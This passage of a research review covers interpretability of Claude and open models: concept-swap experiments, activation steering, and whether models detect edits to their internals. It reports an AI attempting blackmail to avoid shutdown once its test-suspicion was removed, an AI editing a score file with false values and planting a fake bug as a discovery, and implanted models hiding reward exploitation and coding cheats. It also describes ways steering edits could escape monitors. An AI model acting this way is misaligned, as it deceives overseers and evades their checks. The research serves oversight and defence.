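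Swaps also changed plans and choices. Given a line of verse ending in "night", the model completed the couplet with "the coming fight", and the lens already listed "fight" at the start of the second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it. In another test, the model had to choose between A and B after reading that its last choice had made it happy or sad. The lens listed words such as "repeat" after a happy choice and "switch" after a sad one. Replacing each concept with the other reversed the model's choice in both cases.

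Gurnee and colleagues tested this systematically on 50 questions, each with one intermediate step that the model did not write out. They replaced the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category and counted a trial as a success only if the answer that fitted the new concept became the model's most likely output. This happened in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. The failures are hard to interpret because the model may have reached those answers by another route, or the lens vector may have been a poor match for the model's own version of the concept.

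In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept typically took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer itself. This counts against a simpler explanation of the successes, that the vector for "spider" overlaps with the vector for "8", so swapping spider for ant brings in a little of "6" directly. If that were the cause, both swaps should work at the same layers.

Arithmetic provides further evidence against this explanation. On the prompt "(4+17)*2+7=", the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. Replacing 42 with 63 changed the model's top answer to 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133 (63 × 2 + 7). If the vector for 63 carried an answer with it, both swaps should have given the same result. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

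### A replication on an open model

Anthropic invited outside researchers to review the work, and their responses appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). One reviewer, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, built a Jacobian lens for the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They needed only 25 prompts instead of a thousand, which makes the work easier for other groups to repeat.

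Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the detailed results were mixed. Swapping a concept that the model was about to report had a weak effect in the expected direction. Tests on prompts in several languages and on misspelled words succeeded. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and Nanda says the cause may be mistakes in the replication or a less capable model.

On two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. "France" and "Paris" may share an element of Frenchness, which a model could combine with the idea of a capital city to reach "Paris" without first identifying the country. Swapping "France" would then work partly because it resembles "Paris", and this simpler explanation would predict that swapping the answer works better.

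Nanda does not think this accounts for Anthropic's results, because the two swaps differ in timing, and he finds the arithmetic results especially convincing. But arithmetic is one of the tests that failed on Qwen. So far, the strongest evidence that models reason through these unstated steps comes only from Anthropic's experiments on its own Claude models.

### One concept in many questions

If a model keeps one shared version of a concept, a single edit should change every answer that depends on it. The same edit, swapping "France" for "China", changed the model's answer from Paris to Beijing for the capital, from French to Chinese for the language, and from Europe to Asia for the continent. Gurnee and colleagues then tested 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, with 12 swaps for each. The model's top answer matched the new concept in 76 of the 192 trials (40%),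 and in 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the swap.

Success rates varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries succeeded, and none of the 48 swaps between numbers did. Swaps between months and swaps between animals succeeded in a combined 34 of 96 trials. Swaps worked best when the original concept was strongly present in the J-space, and numbers were only weakly present. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens vectors for number words may not match the way it represents them.

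The results at double strength show more about how far an operator can force an answer than about how the model normally reaches one. In the spider example, a double-strength swap would remove 5 units of "spider" from a state that contained only 3.

### Inside and outside the J-space

A concept may also have a representation outside the J-space that affects the answer just as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues computed a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the model's internal states over prompts that implied the concept and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split each vector into a part inside the J-space, with roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a much larger part outside it. They swapped each part separately in 90 two-step questions.

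They made a similar comparison for the task of naming a silently chosen item, counting a swap as successful if the new item entered the model's five most likely answers.

| What the researchers swapped | Two-step questions: answer followed | Naming task: new item in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% | 88% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 61% | 59% |
| Part outside the J-space | 28% | 5% |
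| Part outside, with re-entry blocked | 6% | 0% |

The last row tests whether the part of a concept's representation outside the J-space affects answers on its own. Changing that part might lead later layers to rebuild the new concept inside the J-space, so the researchers held the relevant J-space values at their original levels. Success on two-step questions then fell from 28% to 6%. Most of a concept's representation therefore lies outside the J-space, but that part affects this kind of reasoning mainly through the J-space. This helps oversight because a monitor would need to watch only a small part of the model's state to follow such reasoning.

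The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information in the brain becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a small shared store that many brain systems can read. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see many parallels between this store and the J-space. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, accept that some representations in these models are unusually accessible but are not yet convinced that they form a single store. The lens selects vectors that can have large effects, so it may have grouped together concepts that influence the model through separate mechanisms. If so, successful swaps of countries and rhymes would be weaker evidence about how the model handles a safety rule.

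### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Tests on eight passages gave the same pattern, even though the lens listed the language about equally often in all the tasks. A concept can therefore be active in the J-space without the model using it for a related task.

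Sometimes a concept appears in the lens only when the model is asked about it. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks its lines in about the right place, but the lens shows no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. The same replacement did not change where the model broke its lines.

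Gurnee and colleagues call tasks flexible if they depend on the J-space and automatic if they don't. To tell them apart, they removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 classified the sentiment of texts, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. With the heaviest version of this removal, its multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero, and its summaries and translations became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

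The model's performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that the written steps replace what the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

This division limits both control and oversight. An operator who edits the J-space can change a conclusion that the model reaches by reasoning, but may not be able to change a habit. The researchers also acknowledge that, for the same reason, training might make a harmful behaviour so automatic that it leaves no trace in the J-space.

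### Telling a model what to think about

Swaps require access to a model's internals. Anyone who can send the model text can also influence its J-space, but less precisely. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. While the model copied, the lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon", along with words for the mental task, such as "thinking" and "imagine". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

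The wording of the instruction made a large difference. If the prompt did not mention a concept, it almost never ranked first in the readout. Mentioning the concept put it first in most trials, and an instruction to focus on it added only a little. An instruction not to think about the concept had about the same effect as mentioning it. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant suppressed it much more, but not completely. Nanda's team repeated these tests on Qwen with moderate success.

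The lens also showed words beginning with "fail" in 93% of trials in which the model was told to keep a concept out of mind, compared with 17% for the same model before it was trained as an assistant. The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model registering its own failure, but it could also be a reaction to the instruction.

A concept may be active because the model is avoiding it, not because the model is about to act on it. In one experiment, a text described croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name a country that the text did *not* describe. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space made the model about five times as likely to name France by mistake, but barely affected its ability to name France when asked to. The model therefore seems to need the concept in order to avoid it. If the same is true of dangerous topics, a monitor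 that flags a model whenever a dangerous concept is active would also flag models that are avoiding the topic.

Instructions also have less effect outside the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the readout. Outside the J-space, a separate measure of how the model represented the code's language barely changed, although real Python code changed it strongly.

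Different concepts can also compete for the J-space. After reading a long list of unrelated words, the model had only about six of them active at once. When a list of colours followed a list of animals, the colours displaced the animals within a few words. In another test, the model did a sum silently. The answer reached the top of the readout in 95% of trials when the model did only the sum, and in 72% when it also had to concentrate on an unrelated concept. An attacker might be able to push a safety rule out of the J-space in a similar way, but these experiments did not involve safety rules.

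### Suspicion of being tested

A model that behaves well in a safety test may do so partly because it recognises the test. Gurnee and colleagues studied this with a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to switch the assistant off. As the model read the emails, the lens listed "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It also listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

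The researchers then removed the lens vectors for 28 words and word fragments related to testing, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the removal. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%) with the removal and in none without it. In most of the remaining runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so suspecting a test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

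Nanda argues that the experiment has a confound. Removing the vector for a word may stop the model from writing that word, and a model that never writes "this is a test" may reason differently from then on. The blackmail would then result from the change in written reasoning, not from the loss of an unspoken suspicion. In 29% of the original runs, or about 52, the model never wrote that it was being tested, and it did not attempt blackmail in any of them. At a rate of 7%, one would expect about four attempts. This suggests that unspoken suspicion also played a part, but these runs may differ from the others in other ways. Removing the vectors for an equal number of unrelated words would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model in general.

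Gurnee and colleagues also built a simple measure of the newer Opus 4.6's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. It compares the readout scores for "fictional" and "simulation" with those for a hundred unrelated words. They tested it against another tool, which translates internal states into sentences. That tool had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts, and the measure separated flagged from unflagged positions with an AUROC of 0.853. Because so few positions were flagged, a measure of this quality would produce many false alarms. The comparison also shows only that the two tools agree, since nobody knows for certain when the model suspected a test.

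Two other checks partly support the measure. Rewriting test prompts to look like real use lowered the average score in all 11 sets of tests, and the drop was statistically clear in eight. But only ten of 16 evaluations scored higher on average than ordinary conversations with Claude, so a low score is weak evidence that a model mistakes a test for real use.

### Hidden conduct in audits

The lens has also picked up signs of misconduct as it happened. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead of improving the system. The lens listed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. In another audit, the model failed to find a bug in some software, so it planted one and presented it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared when the model changed course, and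 "fake" appeared before it wrote any word related to deception. The lens has also shown "injection" and "fake" for planted search results.

Gurnee and colleagues chose these examples from transcripts in which they already knew what the model had done. The examples show that the lens can reveal misconduct, but not how often it misses misconduct or raises a false alarm. Nanda expects many false positives, and recommends the lens more for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

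Models with deliberately implanted faults allow a fairer test because researchers can compare them with a normal version. One model had learned to exploit the biases of the systems that score its answers, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readout even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never appeared in the normal version's readout. Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Its readout contained words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of its replies to ordinary coding requests, while the normal version's contained almost none. Nanda was impressed by the first result, but warns that this kind of training tends to keep a model focused on the narrow subject it was trained on. A fault that develops by accident may therefore be less visible.

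The lens has one vector per token, so it shows "blackmail" only as the fragment "black" and becomes much less reliable as words get longer. Gurnee and colleagues developed an alternative that learns a vector for each of about 12,700 common words. It handles longer words, but researchers must choose the vocabulary in advance, and it sometimes shows the model's final answer instead of the intermediate steps. The original lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. A readout with "blackmail" and "executive" would look much the same whether the model was planning blackmail, refusing to commit it or summarising someone else's plan.

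This loss of detail showed when the researchers gave the lens to an automated auditor, a language model that had to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. With the lens, the auditor did about as well as with the sentence-producing tool on four transcripts, and clearly worse on the other two. One of those two involved a question about cheating, and the lens gave words like "reward", which were too vague to answer it. The sentence-producing tool had an advantage because the researchers had taken the correct answers from earlier work with it.

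### Training what comes to mind

If models reason with concepts they are ready to put into words, then teaching a model what to say about a situation should also change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They let Haiku 4.5 work on each of ten thousand tasks for a while, then interrupted it with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" Haiku 4.5 itself wrote the target answers, with the help of principles from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The researchers then trained the model to give these answers without being shown the principles. They trained it only on the answers, never on its conduct in the tasks.

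In the tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect. In one test, the model was given 27 transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, and was asked for a progress report. Its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 (full admission) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). Another test gave the model 100 professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. Its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because it refused more often and told the user about the instructions. Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had become more active in the J-space.

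Removing these concepts again tested whether they had caused the improvement. The trained model's score on the fabrication test rose from 0.07 to 0.22, while the untrained model's score stayed at 0.25, so most of the improvement depended on the new concepts.

The deception test gave a less clear result. Removing the concepts raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48. The gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three quarters of the benefit remained. That remaining benefit may depend on concepts missing from the researchers' list of ethical words, or on changes the lens cannot detect. An operator who relied on the J-space to check whether such training worked could therefore miss much of what changed.

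## Activation steering: its effect on attention, and whether the model notices

The J-space swaps exchanged one named concept for another. Most activation steering is less precise, because the operator adds the same vector at every step, for example to make all the model's answers more truthful. The vector can change which tokens the attention heads attend to, what information they copy from those tokens, or both, and it often damages abilities unrelated to the intended behaviour. Sometimes the model reports the disturbance, or corrects its own answer while the vector is still being added.

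### How a steering vector moves attention

The simplest case is query steering, in which the operator adds a vector to a head's queries. A head uses its queries only to score the keys, so the vector can have an effect only by changing the attention weights. Query steering therefore falls between attention steering and activation steering, which *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) treats as separate.

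Luo and colleagues derive the effect in a few lines. If the operator adds a vector *r*, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to the query at position *i*, the new score for token *j* is

$$s'_{ij} = \frac{(q_i + \lambda r)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} = s_{ij} + \delta_j, \qquad \delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Each token's score shifts by an amount that depends on how well the vector matches that token's key. Because softmax responds only to differences between scores, what matters for two tokens *j* and *m* is the difference between their shifts:

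$$\delta_j - \delta_m = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d}}\; r\cdot(k_j - k_m)$$

Suppose two tokens each have half of a head's attention, and the vector raises the first token's score by 3 and the second's by 2. The relative shift is 1, so the ratio of their weights changes from 1:1 to *e*:1, and the split becomes 73% to 27%. Doubling the vector's strength doubles the relative shift to 2, which gives 88% to 12%.

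By contrast, adding the same vector to every key does not change the attention weights, because it shifts all the scores in a row by the same amount.

### Focus tokens and tail tokens

To see where steering moves attention, Luo and colleagues split the tokens in ordinary tasks into two groups for each head. The focus tokens are the smallest set that holds 80% of the head's attention, and the tail tokens are the rest. Steering often moved attention from the focus tokens to the tail, and stronger steering moved more. If a vector raises every tail token's score by 1 relative to the focus tokens, the focus tokens' share of attention falls from 80% to about 60%.

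This loss may cause the model to overlook facts in its prompt. Luo and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards power-seeking and gave it school mathematics problems. In one problem, a pizza delivery cost $15 and the model had to find the total with a tip of one fifth. The steered model replied that it could not solve the problem because the cost of the pizza was missing.

Query steering cannot work without moving attention. If the vector is at right angles to every difference between keys, all the relative shifts are zero, so the head's attention weights and output stay the same. Most of the steering effect disappeared even when Luo and colleagues removed only the directions that account for 20% of the variation between keys. Steering seems to depend on the same directions that the head uses to tell tokens apart.

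Their solution, called steering via key-orthogonal projections, blocks only the movement between focus and tail tokens. They first run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary examples and record the keys of both groups. For each head, they then find the few directions that account for 90% of the squared differences between focus keys and tail keys. If the columns of a matrix *U* hold these directions, the corrected vector is

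$$\tilde{r} = r - U U^\top r$$

The corrected vector can still move attention among the focus tokens or among the tail tokens. Luo and colleagues apply the correction only to the 20% of heads in which the original vector would most disturb the gap between the two groups, and use the original vector in the other heads.

They report that the correction reduces the loss of ability by a factor of five to seven and keeps over 95% of the steering effect. Some results for Llama 3.1 8B follow, with ability scores averaged over four steering goals.

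| Test | No steering | Query steering | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking, when steered towards it (1 to 4) | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Truthfulness, when steered towards it | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| School mathematics | 75.2% | 22.5% | 66.6% |
| Science questions | 66.3% | 34.2% | 65.0% |
| Common-sense completion | 70.5% | 38.3% | 65.2% |

On the pizza problem, the model with the corrected vector gave the right total, $18, and added a remark about building strategic influence. The mathematics scores come from only 100 questions. Some other methods also steered more strongly but reduced performance more. One that adds the vector to the whole input of the attention step reached 2.91 on power-seeking, but its mathematics score fell to 10.2%.

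The correction helped more in long texts, where dilution has already weakened attention to any one passage. Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks while it looked up a fact hidden in filler text. As the text grew from about 1,000 tokens to 16,000, the share of answers in quotation marks fell from 89% to 36% with ordinary query steering, and from 85% to 72% with the corrected vector. At 16,000 tokens, the model found the fact in 98% of trials without steering, 73% with ordinary query steering and 88% with the correction. The experiment tested only one formatting task on one model.

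Luo and colleagues also tested the two parts of the vector separately in the selected heads. The part that the correction keeps produced most of the steering effect, and the part it removes caused most of the loss of ability. This is good evidence that moving attention away from the focus tokens causes the loss. Luo and colleagues suspect that the remaining effect comes from shifts among the focus tokens, but have not tested this directly.

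### Steering that barely uses attention weights

Many operators add the vector to the residual stream instead, where it can change queries, keys, values and the small networks between attention steps. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) asked which of these routes matters for refusal. In three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, they added a refusal vector to make the models refuse harmless requests and subtracted it to make them comply with harmful ones.

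Cheng and colleagues then repeated the steering with every attention score frozen at its unsteered value. The vector could therefore change the information the heads copied, but not how they distributed their attention. Steering performance fell by only 8.83%. The researchers also traced the connections that carry the effect. Of the most important connections, most led into values, the small networks and the model's final output step, and almost none led into queries or keys.

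This does not contradict Luo and colleagues, because query steering can act only through the attention weights. Together, the two studies show that shifting attention can be enough to change a model's behaviour, but that an operator can also change behaviour while leaving the attention weights almost the same, as Yin and colleagues did when they suppressed refusal. A monitor that reads only attention weights could easily miss such an edit.

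Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal, which a single direction captures unusually well. Other behaviours may depend more on which tokens the model attends to.

### Correcting course under steering

A model sometimes returns to its task while the steering vector is still pushing it away. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered them towards unrelated topics. They took the vectors from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal state into many features, some of which match recognisable topics. They set the steering strength so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average, compared with about 90 without steering.

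In one example, a steering vector for body positions led Llama 3.3 70B to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama 3.3 70B openly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8%. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. The 3.8% includes small improvements as well as full recoveries, but excludes answers that returned to the subject without an explicit correction. The study tested only one large model, so it cannot show whether size, design or training explains the difference.

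The restarts may show that the model monitors its own internal state or, more simply, that it reacts to the off-topic words it has written. McKenzie and colleagues tested the simpler explanation by taking the openings of answers that the steered model had later corrected and giving them to an unsteered copy as if it had written them. The unsteered copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the same comparison. About 95% of the unsteered copy's restarts improved its answer, against about 50% under steering. The text alone is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the steering vector makes the correction harder.

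The model's improvement after the restart is harder to explain. In 447 cases, the researchers compared how well the model stayed on topic with the vector still active. Its text scored 8.7 with no correction, 30.4 after a passage of on-topic text from an unsteered model, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may be a stronger cue than ordinary text, or from something inside the model that counteracts the vector.

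Some evidence suggests that features inside the model contribute to its corrections. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features that responded differently to answers that matched their questions than to answers shuffled among the questions. Setting these features to zero lowered the rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features did not lower it. Most corrections still occurred, so these features can be only part of the cause.

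Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic had a larger effect, raising successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. Training the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

### Training models to report steering

Detecting steering is a separate ability from recovering from it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added vectors representing single concepts to the internal states of Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an "injected thought". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms.

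*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained seven open models to detect when a steering vector had been injected into their activations and to name the concept it represented. The training covered 500 concepts and included trials with no vector, trials with random vectors, and trials in which the prompt suggested the wrong concept. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2%. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the seven reported an injection on the trials without a vector.

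The detector recognizes fewer kinds of vector than these figures suggest. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained it on the usual average-difference vectors. When they computed vectors for the same purpose by other methods, Gemma 2 9B detected 64% to 96% of those pointing in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but only 1% to 9% of those pointing in clearly different directions. An attacker could therefore avoid detection by using a method that produces a vector with a clearly different direction, as long as it still steered the model as intended.

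Detection did not help the models resist steering. The researchers computed vectors that pushed models towards particular wrong answers to factual questions. All five models gave those wrong answers more often after the training. The rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% in Gemma 2 9B, and from 24.2% to 28.6% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Part of the increase arose because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, and an incoherent answer counts as a failure to produce the chosen wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent, and their fluent answers were disproportionately the wrong ones.

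The training also weakened refusal. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%. With a vector for compliance, its rate was 32 to 36 percentage points above the original model's at every strength, so much of that gap existed without the vector. Gemma 2 9B's score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0% after the training. Applying only 70% of the training's change to the model raised the score to 66.5% but cut detection from 95% to 77%.

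Fonseca Rivera and Africa followed the injected vectors through Gemma's later layers to explain why the model can detect an injection without resisting it. Vectors for different concepts began in different directions and gradually turned towards a shared one. When they added the final, rotated vector directly near the output, the model was as likely to report an injection as when the vector had passed through the layers normally. They interpret this to mean that the shared direction leads to a report, while the vector's effect on the rest of the answer continues unchanged.

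### Detection without special training

Models not trained for the task can also detect some injections. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, using 500 concepts. They found two groups of features between the injection and the answer. The first, which they call gates, promotes the answer "No" and is most active when there is no injection. The second consists of hundreds of thousands of features that each respond weakly to certain kinds of disturbance. Together, these features suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes".

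Returning the main gates to their normal activity during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' suppressed activity into a run with no injection made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates therefore help determine whether the model reports an injection, though other parts of the model also contribute.

The ability to detect injections appeared during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Before any such training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from each training stage, earlier training on example answers was not enough to produce the ability.

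Macar and colleagues suspected that models also learn to deny having thoughts, which would hide some of what they detect. Removing Gemma's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A small trained vector, added to the model at all times, raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts without false alarms. The model therefore has much more information about injections than its ordinary answers show. But removing refusal to get better reports would do an operator more harm than good, and the side effects of Fonseca Rivera and Africa's training suggest that better reporting and refusal can conflict.

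### An internal edit or an odd prompt

A low rate of false alarms does not show that the model has detected an injected thought, because researchers measure false alarms without a vector. They would therefore miss a vector that simply makes the model say "yes" more often. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), Hahami, Sinha and Jain report this problem in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering made the model lean towards "yes" as much when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater as when they asked about an injected thought.

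This bias toward "yes" is unlikely to explain all the results in larger models. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and steered the model along the direction from the first concept to the second, then in the opposite direction. In 23.3% of pairs, the model detected the steering both times. A single direction that promotes "yes" could not produce this result, because reversing the vector would promote "no".

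Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a different objection. In an experiment with only normal and injected trials, "someone edited my internal state" and "my internal state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so correct answers cannot show which of the two the model has detected. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to mention it constantly.

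When Gemma 3 27B had to choose between "injection" and "no injection", it never claimed an injection in normal trials. It claimed an injection in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and in 48.5% of trials with the strange prompt. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one version of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B classified real injections as injections in 40% of trials and as prompt manipulation in 38%. Singh and colleagues conclude that models may be detecting that something is odd, without specifically detecting an internal edit.

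Llama could distinguish strange prompts from injections to some extent, since it labelled only 17% of the strange prompts as injections. The experiment may also make the distinction unusually hard. Singh and colleagues searched for the layer at which each model detected injections best, and for Llama 3.1 70B this was layer 2 of 80. An edit so close to the input may resemble unusual text more than an edit in the middle layers does, which is where Macar and colleagues made theirs.

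*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, steering one existing token and adding one token to the prompt produce exactly the same output from an attention head. Later parts of the model that depend only on this output could not distinguish the two.

Singh and colleagues also set a stricter standard for calling such reports introspection. First, the report must depend on information that the input does not reveal, which injection experiments ensure by design. Second, the model must represent its own state as a state, not merely react to it. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector became too long could detect injections accurately without meeting the second condition. By this standard, passing their three-way test would not demonstrate introspection, though they do not claim that models lack it.

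An operator who wants to detect tampering could set an alarm for anything unusual. It would catch some edits, but it would also go off for strange prompts, so the operator could not tell from the alarm whether someone had changed the model's internals.

### Finding where the edit was

Asking a model where an edit occurred avoids some of these problems. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three models a text with ten labelled tokens, injected a vector at one of the tokens or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". A general tendency to say "yes" does not help with this task, and the text gives no clue to the position because it is the same whether or not a vector is injected.

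The models named the correct position in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten positions. The choice of concepts favoured the models, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 that each model had located best in earlier trials. In trials without an injection, the models correctly answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time.

In this task, two small groups of attention heads influenced what the model reported about its own internal state. A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether it reported a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it named. When the researchers injected a vector at one token but redirected the router heads' attention to the text after a second token, the model most often named the second token, although the effect was weaker in Gemma 3 12B.

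Zou and colleagues reject the contrast between introspection and detecting anomalies. They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the model's report depends on that change and the edit does not simply push it towards a particular answer.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked how difficult the location task is. They injected vectors into one of nine sentences and trained a simple probe to identify the sentence from the model's state just before it answered. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right in 98.3% of trials, while the model's answers were no better than chance. By the end of base-model training, the probe was right in 99.1% of trials and the model in 89.6%.

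The probe scored 37.2% even on the untrained network, against a chance level of about 11%, so the network's architecture alone carries a trace of the edit to later tokens. A model that reports the edit's location may therefore be using information that is easy to extract, and its success is weak evidence that it could report its reasons for an answer. However, the probe does not show that the model uses the trace the probe detects.

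Performance also depended heavily on where the vector was added. The finished base model located 89.6% of vectors added at the first layer, but only 37.7% of equally strong ones added six layers later. Half of the vectors in these trials were random, so an overall rate of 89.6% means that the model located at least 79% of the random ones. The models that Zou and colleagues tested, by contrast, did worse than chance with random vectors.

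Such differences make random vectors a difficult control. Researchers usually give them the same length as the concept vectors, but Ferrara points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) that vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to different degrees. A model may therefore ignore a random vector because the vector is less disruptive, not because it lacks a meaning.

A model can also contain information about an edit, and act differently because of it, without reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a pain-related state into models. The state changed what the models did and remained readable where they formed their answers. Researchers could also train a model to name it without error. Yet the models did not report it more often than in matched control trials, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points. A model's denial is therefore poor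 evidence that nobody has edited it.

### Resistance as protection and as an obstacle

A model would be harder to misuse if it recovered from edits such as the removal of its refusal direction. But safety researchers rely on the same kind of edit, for instance to make models more honest. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish a helpful edit from a hostile one, so resistance would interfere with both.

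The measured resistance is too weak to do much of either. Even when the model was instructed to stay on track, more than 85% of steered answers contained no successful open correction. The experiments also used only irrelevant topics, and the unsteered copy's restarts show that off-topic text can trigger a correction by itself. An answer that complies with a harmful request is on topic, so it may not give the model a similar cue.

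Fonseca Rivera and Africa warn that a model able to detect steering could behave differently when it does, in which case a test that uses steering would mislead overseers. This could affect experiments like the one in which Gurnee and colleagues removed concepts related to testing from Sonnet 4.5. The detection studies added vectors and did not test whether models notice a missing concept, so they don't show whether Sonnet 4.5 could have detected that edit.

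An operator worried about tampering might want a model that reports edits, even if it cannot resist them. But someone with enough access to add a vector could also change the report, for example by redirecting the router heads. Zou and colleagues suggest monitoring the gate heads to check whether a steered model has detected an edit. This check would not rely on the model's answer, but it would be trustworthy only if the attacker could not also alter the gate heads or the monitor.

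## Studies of written reasoning: which steps the conclusion depends on

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, each word becomes input for the words that follow. The reasoning is often much longer than the prompt. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied responses to difficult mathematics problems that averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Reasoning of that length can dilute the attention on the rules and the request, as a longer prompt does. Researchers have found that long harmless reasoning before a harmful request weakens refusal. Dilution would have this effect, although other causes may contribute.

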